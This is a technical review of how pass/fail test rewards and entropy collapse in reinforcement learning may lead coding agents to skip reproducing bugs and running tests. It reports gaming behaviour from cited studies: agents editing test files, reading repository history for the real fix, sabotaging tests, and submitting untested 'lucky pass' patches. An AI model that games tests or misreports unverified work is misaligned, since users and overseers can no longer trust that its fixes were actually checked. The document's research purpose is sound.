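# Entropy collapse and skipped verification in coding agents trained on test outcomes

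## How a coding agent is trained on test results

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository by issuing commands. Software called the harness gives the model its prompt and tools, executes each command and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits its work. Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. For software tasks, the score usually comes from tests. An attempt scores 1 if a set of hidden tests passes after the agent's edit, and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. A process reward is given for steps along the way, such as running a test, whether or not the final fix is right.

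Outcome rewards don't supervise how an agent works, so it might stop reading the relevant code, reproducing the bug, and running tests before and after an edit (the checking steps). If training also makes the agent's choices much less random, which is called entropy collapse, the agent might rarely try those steps again. No experiment has yet established this whole sequence, and there is evidence for and against its individual parts.

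Most of the evidence comes from a few shared sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that human reviewers have vetted. R2E-Gym is a training collection of procedurally built repository environments where an agent can run code. SWE-smith is a large dataset of software-engineering tasks for training agents.

### One bug, from issue to score

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, print one task in full. It comes from DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user builds a dataset of ten rows, drops the first row, writes the shortened data back and asks for the dataset's shape. The answer should be nine rows, but the library still reports ten. The user pastes a short script and adds that the fix is probably simple. It was: the developers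 added a single line, which sets a flag called `legacy_metadata` to true in the method that writes the data back. (Presumably the flag makes the library recompute the shape instead of trusting a stored one.)

The agent sees the issue text and a copy of the repository in a sandbox. It can run shell commands, search and open files, replace a range of lines, and submit. Each turn consists of free-form reasoning and exactly one command. For example, a careful agent might search for the two methods the issue mentions, open the file that contains them and read both. It would then save the user's script to a temporary file, run it and see ten rows where there should be nine. Next, it would edit the method, rerun the script, see nine rows, run the existing tests for that module, delete the temporary file and submit. The complete record of messages, commands and edits is one rollout.

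The hidden tests run only after that. This task has one, which repeats the user's scenario and requires the row count to fall from ten to nine. Tasks in this format can also list existing tests that must keep passing, but the list for this task is empty. A patch that fixed the shape but broke something else in the library would therefore still get a reward of 1. A rollout that opened the file, guessed the right line and submitted without running anything would get the same reward.

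The system prompt can also encourage an agent to check its work during such a rollout. The one Golubev and colleagues use includes advice to reproduce the error first, rerun the script after the edit and make sure existing tests pass. Following this advice earns no reward in itself.

The agent must not have access to the tests while it works, or the score may no longer measure whether it solved the task. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) copy the test files into the sandbox only after the agent has finished. Before adding their defences, they found that agents edited test files in 2.4 to 19.4% of cases and read the repository's history, which may contain the real fix, in 4.6 to 20.5%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, describes a setup that cuts the sandbox off from the internet and filters the agent's commands, partly to prevent the agent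 from earning the reward by sabotaging the tests.

A run can score 0 even when much of its work is correct. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the untrained model's median failed run on one 113-task benchmark passed 86% of the tests it was supposed to fix. A binary reward gives that run a 0, the same score as a run that changed nothing.

### From comparing patches to running tests

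In *SWE-RL* (February 2025), Wei, Duchenne and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on software issues without running tests or any other code. The prompt contained the issue and the full text of the relevant files, and the model replied once with a patch. A badly formatted reply scored −1. Any other reply scored between 0 and 1, according to how closely its text matched the patch that the human developers had merged. Wei and colleagues say they avoided execution because it is expensive and because few real repositories came with an environment in which their code would run.

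The resulting model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified when it generated 500 patches per problem and a fixed pipeline used reproduction tests to pick one.

Text similarity is only a rough measure of correctness. In the DeepChem case, a patch that wrongly set the flag to false would differ from the real fix by one word and score close to 1, while a working fix written differently could score poorly. A model that answers in a single turn also cannot run commands during training. It cannot reproduce a bug or run a test, so this kind of training could neither teach nor erode those habits.

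Golubev and colleagues instead trained a model to work in live repositories over many turns. They narrowed 21,336 tasks to 7,249, partly by removing those whose tests gave different results across 50 runs. They ran the original model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) ten times on each task and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 rollouts that passed, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from about 11% to about 20%. Reinforcement learning on test results then raised the score to 39.0%.

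Their reward also included a penalty that grew with every step from the tenth onward. In the first stage of training, which allowed 40 steps, each further step reduced the reward by one thirtieth of a point. A correct fix after 25 steps was therefore worth 0.5, and one that used all 40 steps was worth 0, the same as a quick failure. The second stage allowed 80 steps, which reduced the penalty per step to one seventieth of a point, and rollouts grew longer. Any change in checking under such a reward could come from the test result or from the step penalty, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

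By the end of 2025, test execution had become the usual reward for this kind of task. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) survey more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and recommend it as the main reward for issue resolution wherever repository tests exist, with similarity and learned judgments only as supplements. Du and colleagues train agents inside existing developer harnesses, such as Claude Code and OpenHands, without changing how those harnesses manage the conversation.

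### From a score to an update

A single 1 or 0 does not indicate whether an attempt was good for its task, since some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind much of this work, handles the problem by comparison. The policy, meaning the model viewed as a probability distribution over its next token or action, attempts the same task several times. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

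$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing rollout gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If 6 of the 8 had passed, the advantages would be +0.58 for a pass and −1.73 for a failure. The rarer result gets the larger advantage in magnitude, whether it is a pass or a failure. When all eight rollouts score the same (a uniform group), every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

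The algorithm then raises the probability of what the policy wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. Every token the model generated in a rollout receives the same advantage. The command that reproduced the DeepChem bug, the edit that fixed it and a pointless detour through the documentation would all get +1.73. In the OpenHands run of Du and colleagues, the average rollout length was about 43,500 tokens at the start and later reached about 90,900, so a single advantage value applies to a very large number of decisions. The update carries no information about which steps mattered, which Golubev and colleagues count among the fundamental difficulties of the method.

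Two devices limit how far the updates move the policy, and the first is clipping. The trainer divides the probability that the current policy gives a token by the probability the token had when the rollout was generated. Once this ratio has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. Golubev and colleagues at first set the limits at 20% downward and 30% upward. A token that started at 0.10 therefore stops contributing once its probability rises above 0.13 in a passing rollout or falls below 0.08 in a failing one. The limits apply to each batch of rollouts, so a probability can still change a lot over hundreds of batches. Du and colleagues instead clip an average ratio for the whole rollout, with limits of 0.03% and 0.04%, so clip ranges from different papers are often not comparable.

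The second device is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of training, and subtracts from the objective a term that grows as the policy moves away from that copy. Unlike clipping, which restrains each update, the KL penalty discourages drift over the whole run. Wei and colleagues include the term, Du and colleagues include it with a small weight of 0.001, and Golubev and colleagues omit it from their objective.

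### Entropy of tokens and entropy of actions

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. In this example, an agent has just edited a file and will either run the tests or submit. The table gives the entropy of that choice for three splits of probability between the two actions. The last column shows, as an illustration, how often a group of eight independent rollouts would contain the rarer action at least once if each rollout faced the choice once.

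| Split between the two actions | Entropy | Chance that at least 1 of 8 rollouts takes the rarer action |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 nats | 99.6% |
| 95/5 | 0.20 nats | 34% |
| 99/1 | 0.06 nats | 8% |

At 99/1 most groups contain no example of the rarer action, and GRPO cannot favour an action that never occurs in its samples. But the formula is blind to which action is the rare one. An agent that tests 99 times in 100 has the same 0.06 nats as an agent that submits untested 99 times in 100. Low entropy is compatible with an excellent habit or a terrible one. (How fast entropy falls depends on the covariance between how probable an action already is and how well it scores.)

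That example concerned actions, but training logs usually show the entropy of the next token, averaged over everything the model wrote. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) defines training entropy this way, over the current batch of rollouts. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) instead estimates entropy from only the ten most probable tokens and averages it over a turn. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) averages over each stretch of reasoning between tool calls.

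Average token entropy reveals little about where a model is uncertain. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports that in agent rollouts on SWE-smith tasks, entropy tends to jump where a new action begins and fall as the action continues. Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared two models that had gone through the same GRPO training from different starting points. One kept more entropy overall, but both were about equally certain of the first few tokens of a command. They differed later in the command, in the arguments, flags and file paths. The extra entropy was mostly variety in how to fill in a command, which is useful for exploration but is not the same as variety in what to do next. *APPO* (2026) points out that high token entropy may also reflect mere indecision over wording.

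A collapse in the choice of actions may also not show up in the average token entropy. Early rollouts in the OpenHands run of Du and colleagues had about 933 tokens per turn. Suppose that one token in each turn determines whether the agent tests, and that this choice goes from 50/50 to 99/1. The average token entropy would fall by about 0.0007 nats. In another run by the same group, the logged entropy started at 0.134 nats, so a drop of that size would be too small to notice on the curve.

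The two can also move in opposite directions. In that other run, which failed, token entropy rose from 0.134 to 0.230 nats while the number of turns per rollout fell from about 19 to about 1. The model had stopped calling tools, and in a typical late rollout it wrote shell commands in its prose, where nothing executed them.

Action entropy is more relevant to skipped checks, but it is measured in two ways that are easy to confuse. *EGSS* (Mao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) computes the entropy of the choice among tools at each step, given everything that has happened so far. On SWE-bench tasks, most steps were nearly predetermined, routine reads and edits, and the choice was open at only a few steps. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) instead counts how often each type of action occurs across a run and takes the entropy of those frequencies (in bits, where 1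 bit is 0.69 nats). This entropy can be high even when the agent has no choice at any step. In Arigbabu's small study, an agent that followed the same five steps every time scored 2.32 bits, the maximum for five types of action. The *EGSS* measure is better for studying entropy collapse because it reflects whether the agent could have acted differently at a given step.

### Counting checks in the logs

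Researchers measure whether an agent checks its work by counting events in the transcripts, because neither kind of entropy shows this. Du and colleagues use fixed rules rather than a second model as judge, so their counts are repeatable but depend on a literal reading of the transcripts. In the first 420 rollouts of their OpenHands run, the agent looked at an average of 3.45 files before its first edit. It reproduced the failure before editing in 6.7% of rollouts and ran the test suite in 85.0%.

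The number of files read before the first edit is a rough measure of investigation. It counts relevant and irrelevant files equally, however closely the agent reads them. The DeepChem fix sits near line 2,290 of a single file, so an agent that read the right method closely and an agent that glanced at the top of the file would both score 1. The count also depends on which commands the rule counts as reading. During training in the OpenHands run, the agent shifted from inspecting files with shell commands to using the harness's own viewing tool. A rule that counted only the viewing tool would have recorded part of that switch as more investigation. More reading is also not always better. *Doing More with Less Tokens* classes 15 or more consecutive turns of only searching and reading as unproductive.

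Reproduction of the bug is harder to detect with a rule. The DeepChem script prints a wrong number instead of crashing, so a rule that requires an error message before the first edit would miss a valid reproduction. A rule that counts creating the script as the first edit would wrongly place the reproduction after that edit. A script that fails because of a missing package may also be counted as a reproduction, even though the failure has nothing to do with the bug. A figure as low as 6.7% may therefore partly reflect the rule as well as the agent's behavior, and the change between two points in training, measured with the same rule, is more informative than the level at either point.

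Tests run after the edit seem the most direct evidence that an agent checked its work, but they don't guarantee a correct patch. Mao and colleagues examined 500 rollouts of the model Kimi-K2-Instruct on SWE-bench Verified. In 440 (88.0%), the agent wrote tests, ran them and revised its patch in response. Of those 440, 157 (35.7%) still ended in a wrong patch. An agent that has misread an issue can write a test based on the same misreading, and the test will pass. Existing tests may not help either, since the DeepChem bug needed a new test to expose it. A count of test runs also omits their timing, which matters because a run before the edit shows what was already broken, while only a run after it can show whether the edit worked.

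Reading the transcripts reveals some of what counting test runs misses. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* compared rollouts of the same tasks before and after training, and listed "narrow testing" as one of the untrained model's typical failures. But it focused mostly on tasks that the untrained model had failed and the trained model had passed, so the comparison is better at explaining successes than at measuring how common any habit is.

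## Why a pass/fail reward can leave checking untaught

One explanation for skipped checks is the reward itself. A pass/fail reward gives a guessed fix and a checked fix the same score, and it provides no signal on tasks where every attempt ends the same way. On other tasks, the benefit of checking may be too small to distinguish from chance, and limits on steps and tokens can cancel that benefit.

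### Lucky and careful fixes get the same score

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents pass the tests despite working badly. They collected 2,614 rollouts of eight models attempting 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the OpenHands harness. A rule-based program labelled each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. For each of the 47 tasks with at least five passing rollouts, they merged passing rollouts into a map of approaches known to work. They then scored every rollout from 0 to 100, mainly on how much of a known approach it covered and whether it moved through the stages in a sensible order.

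A "lucky pass" is a passing rollout that scores below 47. The cutoff comes from a pilot study, where a similar score of about 46 best separated passing from failing rollouts. Of the 1,136 passing rollouts on the 47 tasks, 122 (10.7%) were lucky passes. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

Two rollouts passed the same task from the Python library Requests, so an outcome reward would give both a 1, although only one tested its fix. GPT-4o found the faulty call, fixed it, added a regression test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes in 11 steps. Its rollout scored 88. Claude Opus 4.6 took four steps, stopped after an edit it never tested, and scored 33.

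Many lucky passes do include some checking, however. Sahoo and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

| Kind of lucky pass | Number | With no verification step |
|---|---|---|
| Short and unverified | 19 | 19 |
| Repeated trial and error | 42 | 17 |
| Incomplete fix that passed anyway | 41 | 18 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 1 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 122 | 57 |

Fifty-seven rollouts, about 5% of all passes, were lucky passes with no verification step. Sahoo and colleagues report "missing verification" in 94.3% of lucky passes, but that label must cover more than a complete lack of verification, since more than half of lucky passes contain some. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 17 of the 19 short, unverified passes.

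Some lucky passes may be due more to the tests than to the agents. The Requests task alone accounts for 16 of the 122. In two of the rollouts that Sahoo and colleagues describe, the agent apparently never edited the library. GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching. A rollout that leaves the library unchanged shouldn't pass, so either the tests could not detect the bug in that environment or the logs missed an edit. If the tests were at fault, a training reward based on them would be 1 for almost any behaviour.

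During training, the equal scores produce equal updates. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, a 2026 paper on rewards for reasoning, states formally that with an outcome-only reward, every correct response in a GRPO group has the same advantage. That advantage applies to the whole rollout, so if the two Requests rollouts had come from one model in training, the update would have reinforced the decision to submit without testing as strongly as the decision to run the tests.

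GRPO reinforces a passing rollout most strongly when passes are rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a passing rollout's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. If four of eight rollouts pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1. If only one passes, it gets √7, or about 2.65. A lucky pass therefore has the most influence on a hard task, where it may be the only pass in the group.

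It is also hard to tell from a single passing rollout whether a check was worthwhile. *TrajEvolve* (2026) tests the value of individual actions in ALFWorld, a simulated household, by deleting one action at a time, replaying the rest and recording whether the task still succeeds. In one successful rollout, where the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table, four actions spent on two unrelated drawers were redundant. Applied to a coding rollout, the same method would probably label a passing test run redundant too, because the patch would be just as correct without it. Checks are useful in rollouts where they catch a mistake, so their value only becomes visible across many rollouts.

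Sahoo and colleagues did not train a model on their rollouts, so their results don't show that lucky passes make agents more careless. Rewarding all passing rollouts equally would not be enough to cause that. If unchecked attempts fail more often, training also discourages them more often. The reward is at fault only if something weakens or reverses that correction.

### Tasks on which every attempt scores the same

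GRPO can only learn from a task if some attempts at it pass and others fail. Suppose each of eight independent attempts passes with probability $p$. All eight pass with probability $p^8$, and all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$. The expected share of uniform groups is therefore:

$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

The table gives this share for several success rates, along with the equivalent for groups of four.

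| Success rate | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 81% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 66% |
| 30% or 70% | 6% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 12.5% |

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the term "zero-variance prompts" for tasks whose attempts all get the same reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a measure of the fraction of tasks whose attempts differ in reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the size of the overall update scales with the spread of rewards, so the training signal weakens as a model's pass rate on its training tasks approaches 0% or 100%.

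The formula assumes that every task is equally hard, so it understates the problem. A model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50%, but all of its groups are uniform. Real task collections lean this way. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two strong models attempt software issues from four public datasets, with 3 to 12 attempts per issue. Most issues were solved either every time or never. The researchers kept only issues with mixed results for fine-tuning and used the same distribution of tasks for reinforcement learning. Their groups contained four rollouts, so even a task with a 30% success rate would produce a uniform group about a quarter of the time.

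When all attempts in a group pass or all fail, careful and careless attempts alike get an advantage of zero, unless the reward also scores intermediate steps. These uniform groups therefore don't push an agent towards skipping checks, but they do remove evidence that could have favoured checking, including most of that evidence on very hard tasks.

The groups that remain on those tasks are not very informative either. At a 5% success rate, about 83% of the mixed groups contain exactly one pass. Suppose that one attempt in ten includes checking, and that checking raises the success rate from 5% to 6%. About 88% of passes would still come from unchecked attempts, because those are more common. In a group with one pass, the pass gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. Attempts with checking get a slightly higher advantage on average, but in most mixed groups the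 only attempt with a positive advantage did not include checking.

### A small benefit can get lost in the noise

Even on tasks of moderate difficulty, it takes many attempts to tell whether checking helps. Suppose, as an illustration, that checking raises the success rate from 30% to 36%. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level needs the following number of rollouts of each kind:

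$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.36 \times 0.64)}{(0.36-0.30)^2} \approx 960$$

A single group is far too small for that. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight check their work and four do not. With the same success rates, the checking rollouts would pass more often in about 42% of such groups and tie with the others in about 29%. In the remaining 29%, they would pass less often, and the update would favour the rollouts that skipped the checks.

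Song and colleagues use 128 rollouts per update, four for each of 32 tasks. If half of all rollouts included checking, collecting 960 with checking and 960 without would take 15 updates. If only one in ten did, reaching the same statistical power would take about 5,500 rollouts, or 43 updates. By then the model would have changed, and the benefit of checking might have changed too.

A 6-point benefit could still shape the model's behaviour long before a researcher could confirm it with a significance test on the logs. Each update moves the model a little, and over many updates random errors tend to cancel while a consistent benefit adds up. But checking could become rare by chance before that happens. Once an agent checks its work in only 1% of attempts, most groups contain no checking rollout to compare with the others.

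### Limits that cut careful work short

Uniform groups and noise only weaken the signal in favour of checking, but a limit on steps or tokens can reverse it. In the illustration above, checking raised the success rate from 30% to 36%. If 20% of checking rollouts run out of budget before they submit, and therefore score 0, the success rate with checking falls to 0.8 × 36% = 28.8%, below the 30% for editing and submitting at once. Once more than one in six checking rollouts runs out of budget, skipping the check has the higher average reward, so more data would not help.

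Song and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a real agent. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on about 60,000 instances drawn from successful rollouts by two stronger models, then began reinforcement learning with the usual pass/fail reward. Each rollout could use at most 150 turns, 108,000 tokens of context and 90 minutes.

Early in training, the agent sometimes got stuck writing and revising unit tests without ever submitting its work. About 20% of rollouts ran out of budget and scored 0. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. When the researchers later tested the patches from these unfinished rollouts, 24.3% already solved the issue, so roughly 5% of all rollouts contained a correct fix but scored 0.

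Song and colleagues attribute the cycles mainly to the agent's lack of confidence, which led it to verify the same work repeatedly. In other cases, the agent wrote tests stricter than the task required and then could not pass them.

Their solution was to have the harness submit the agent's work when a rollout runs out of budget, running the hidden tests on the repository as it stands. A correct patch submitted this way earns 0.5 instead of 1, and a wrong one still earns 0. The agent also sees how many steps remain after each turn. With these changes, the average reward rose from about 0.35 and then levelled off, and training remained stable. Leaving unfinished rollouts out of the update, as the developers of the agent DeepSWE had recommended, led to another collapse in this setting.

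The new reward would also change the result of the illustration. If 24.3% of the unfinished checking rollouts contained a correct patch and each earned 0.5, the average reward for checking would be 0.288 + 0.2 × 0.243 × 0.5 ≈ 0.312, again above the 0.30 for skipping.

*SWE-Master* is good evidence that a budget can penalise careful work, but much weaker evidence that agents respond by skipping checks. The agent tested too much, and about three quarters of the unfinished rollouts did not contain a correct patch, so a score of 0 was accurate for most of them. Song and colleagues describe the result as a collapse in training and do not report a shift towards quick, untested submissions.

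A penalty on each step discourages checking more directly. In the first stage of training by Golubev and colleagues, each step beyond the tenth reduced the reward by one thirtieth of a point. Suppose an agent normally submits after 20 steps, when a correct fix earns 0.67. With a 30% success rate, its passes earn an average of 0.20 per attempt. If checking adds five steps and raises the success rate to 36%, a correct fix earns only 0.50 and the average falls to 0.18. In this example, checking increases the average only if it adds three steps or fewer. Writing and running a script that reproduces the bug, rerunning it after the edit and running the existing tests could easily take more than that.

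The standard GRPO formula can also favour short rollouts, because it divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A token in a passing rollout of 20,000 tokens gets twice the weight of a token in a passing rollout of 40,000. Among failed rollouts, the formula favours long ones because each token gets a smaller penalty, so the net effect on checking is unclear. Song and colleagues avoid the issue by dividing by a fixed constant.

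### When the reward would still favour checking

Outcome rewards can also encourage good habits that they don't measure. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for GRPO. They consider a model that writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $c$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$, and unsound reasoning does so with probability $\beta$. For large groups, the expected advantages are:

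$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If sound reasoning succeeds more often ($\alpha > \beta$) and the group contains both passes and failures, the first value is positive and the second is negative. On average, training then makes sound reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

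Wen and colleagues proved this for reasoning chains, in a simplified version of GRPO without clipping or a KL penalty. Applying the result to coding agents is an analogy, with checked rollouts in place of sound reasoning. Suppose half of all rollouts include checks, and that 36% of those pass, compared with 30% of the rest. The expected advantage is then about +0.06 for checking and −0.06 for skipping, so the reward favours checking only slightly. In the same groups, a pass gets about +1.42 and a failure about −0.70, so luck affects a single rollout's advantage far more than checking does.

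How fast the habit of checking grows also depends on how common it already is. In a simple model where the agent makes one choice between checking and skipping, the expected push towards checking is proportional to $c(1-c)$, where $c$ is the fraction of rollouts that include checks. This factor is 0.25 when half of rollouts include checks and about 0.01 when only 1% do, which makes the push roughly 25 times weaker. Training still favours checking in that case, but a rare habit takes a long time to grow.

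Wen and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained models by comparing a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome-only training on mathematics. A second language model judged whether the reasoning was correct. After training, the model was more likely to produce a correct answer with correct reasoning, whether it had one attempt or as many as 1,024. The improvement began early in training.

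Results on other tasks are less favourable. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzles and similar tasks. To measure whether a model used its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and recorded how much the probability of the final answer changed. If it hardly changed, the answer was effectively fixed before the model started to reason.

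Outcome-only training improved accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the model's answers came to depend less on its reasoning. This dependence increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where the trained model made little use of its reasoning, training it to answer directly worked about as well.

The two findings are compatible. Wen and colleagues studied difficult mathematics, where correct reasoning makes a correct answer more likely. Many of the puzzles in the other study could be learned without written reasoning, so the reward did little to make the model rely on it, which corresponds to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ being nearly equal in the formula. The reward could likewise do little to encourage checking when software tasks are easy, or when their hidden tests miss the mistakes a check might catch. In the DeepChem task, for example, running the existing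 tests after the edit might have shown that the patch had broken something else, but none of those tests counted towards the reward.

Training favours skipping on average only if checking lowers the reward the agent receives. A tight budget or a step penalty can cause this even when checking leads to better patches. If checking doesn't affect the reward, training doesn't systematically push the habit in either direction, and it can drift. If checking does help, but the rollouts in most groups all pass or all fail, or hardly any rollouts include checks, the habit may stay about as common as it was before training. The agent might still lose it through chance or some other pressure, but the pass/fail reward would not have favoured skipping.

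After Song and colleagues changed their reward, which still gave no credit for running a test, their agent's rollouts grew longer during training. On SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 57.8% to 61.4%, and it ran more shell commands and made more edits than before reinforcement learning. They interpret this as more testing and debugging, although the counts don't separate test runs from other shell commands.

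## Rewards for how the agent works

A pass/fail reward can give a careful fix and a lucky one the same score. One remedy, which several groups have tried, is to add a process reward that scores how the agent works. This reward comes from fixed rules, a language model that reads the transcript, or measurements of the repository taken while the agent works. Process rewards can change how often an agent tests, sometimes by a lot. But in the experiments below, the largest change in testing did not come with an increase in solved tasks. The reward that increased solved tasks the most gives no credit for testing.

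### How a second score changes the update

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, work out when an extra reward can help. They write a rollout's reward as $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome, $\Phi$ is the process score and $\beta$ is its weight. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, and the variance of the rewards in a group has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

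In a uniform group every rollout has the same $O$, so the first and last terms are zero and the update depends only on differences in $\Phi$. Suppose four rollouts all fail, and the two that ran the tests earn a bonus of 0.2. The rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two that ran the tests get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1.

In a uniform group, a bonus of 0.02 would produce almost the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Two of the designs below avoid this problem by comparing each rollout's reward with the average of the others and leaving out the division.

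The last term matters in mixed groups. If rollouts that test also pass more often, the term is positive and the bonus reinforces testing that the outcome score already rewards. If rollouts that test run out of budget and fail, the term is negative and the outcome score discourages the testing that the bonus rewards.

### Rules for single actions

Li and Shi attach their process reward to single actions. A rule engine, which is ordinary code with no model, checks each action and the state before it. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens receive a penalty, $-\lambda$. If it fulfils an outstanding duty, such as testing an untested edit, its tokens receive a credit, $+\beta$. The trainer normalises these signals separately from the outcome and then combines the two. Unlike the outcome advantage, this reward can target the specific command that broke a rule or fulfilled a duty.

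They tried this on SWE-smith tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved essentially none of them. The rules gave credit for running tests and making verifiable edits. They penalised rerunning a failed command and editing without testing. Each version of the reward had two training runs:

| Average per rollout | Outcome reward only | With process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Productive actions, end of training | about 1.5 in both runs | 6.5 and 11.4 |
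| Test runs, end of training | not stated in numbers | 7.6 and 12.9 |
| Tasks solved | about 0 | about 0 |

With the outcome reward alone (first column), the number of productive actions stayed at about 1.5 from the first iteration to the last. Training on failures that all scored the same didn't change the agent's habits, which fits the earlier argument that groups with identical scores don't push an agent towards skipping checks.

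The second column is harder to interpret. Li and Shi concede that test runs rose partly because the reward gave credit for them. They cite the drop in repeated errors and untested edits as independent evidence, since the credits don't affect those. But the penalties do, so the reward encouraged that change too. The experiment shows that a process reward can train a habit when the outcome provides no learning signal. It can't show that the habit was useful, and Li and Shi attribute the lack of solved tasks to the weakness of the model.

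The paper also calls for some caution because it is a preprint from a company that sells phone-call agents. According to its acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction.

A second experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent performs with shell commands. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. Over five runs, violations averaged 0.66 per rollout with the penalty and 3.71 without it. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within one standard deviation. The penalised agent also took more productive actions, about 13 per rollout compared with about 4, so it did not reduce violations by doing less. This is better evidence than the SWE-smith runs that penalties can change conduct, but deleting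 files is a different fault from skipping a test, and the success rate was already so low that the penalty had little room to reduce it.

Credit for an action can reinforce it only if the agent sometimes takes that action. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent must read an access file and request permission before it writes to a protected file. If it skips either step, the write appears to succeed but does nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt stated the rule, so there was nothing to reward. Every method that relied on reward alone ended with a success rate of zero. Adding a single synthetic demonstration raised success on held-out tasks to 100%. If a coding agent has entirely stopped reproducing bugs, a credit for reproducing them would probably fail in the same way until training included an example.

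### The policy as judge of its own rollouts

Fixed rules can be used to count tests but not to judge whether a search was sensible. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the policy itself make that judgment, in a method called Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR).

The agent attempts a task eight times, and hidden tests divide the rollouts into passes and failures. The current policy then compares pairs of rollouts that had the same outcome. Its input includes every command, the outputs (with long ones shortened) and a few counts, such as the number of commands run after the last edit. The reasoning is left out. For each pair, the policy picks the better rollout and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. Among failures, it is instructed to favour progress towards the real bug, useful evidence and sensible edits.

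A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise wins into a ranking, gives each rollout a score. The method sets scores close to the average to zero and rescales the rest to a number $q$ between −1 and 1. The final reward is:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + a_1 q & \text{if the tests pass} \\ a_0 q & \text{if they fail} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } a_0 + a_1 < 1$$

The lowest possible reward for a pass is $1 - a_1$ and the highest for a failure is $a_0$. Since $a_0 + a_1$ is less than 1, no failure can outscore a pass. The main experiments rank only the failures, with $a_0 = 0.15$ and $a_1 = 0$, so failures score between −0.15 and +0.15 and every pass scores exactly 1.

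This is one of the designs that don't divide by the standard deviation, so its bonus stays small. In a group of eight failures, the best possible rollout gets an advantage of about 0.17, while the only passing rollout in a group of eight gets 1, about six times as much.

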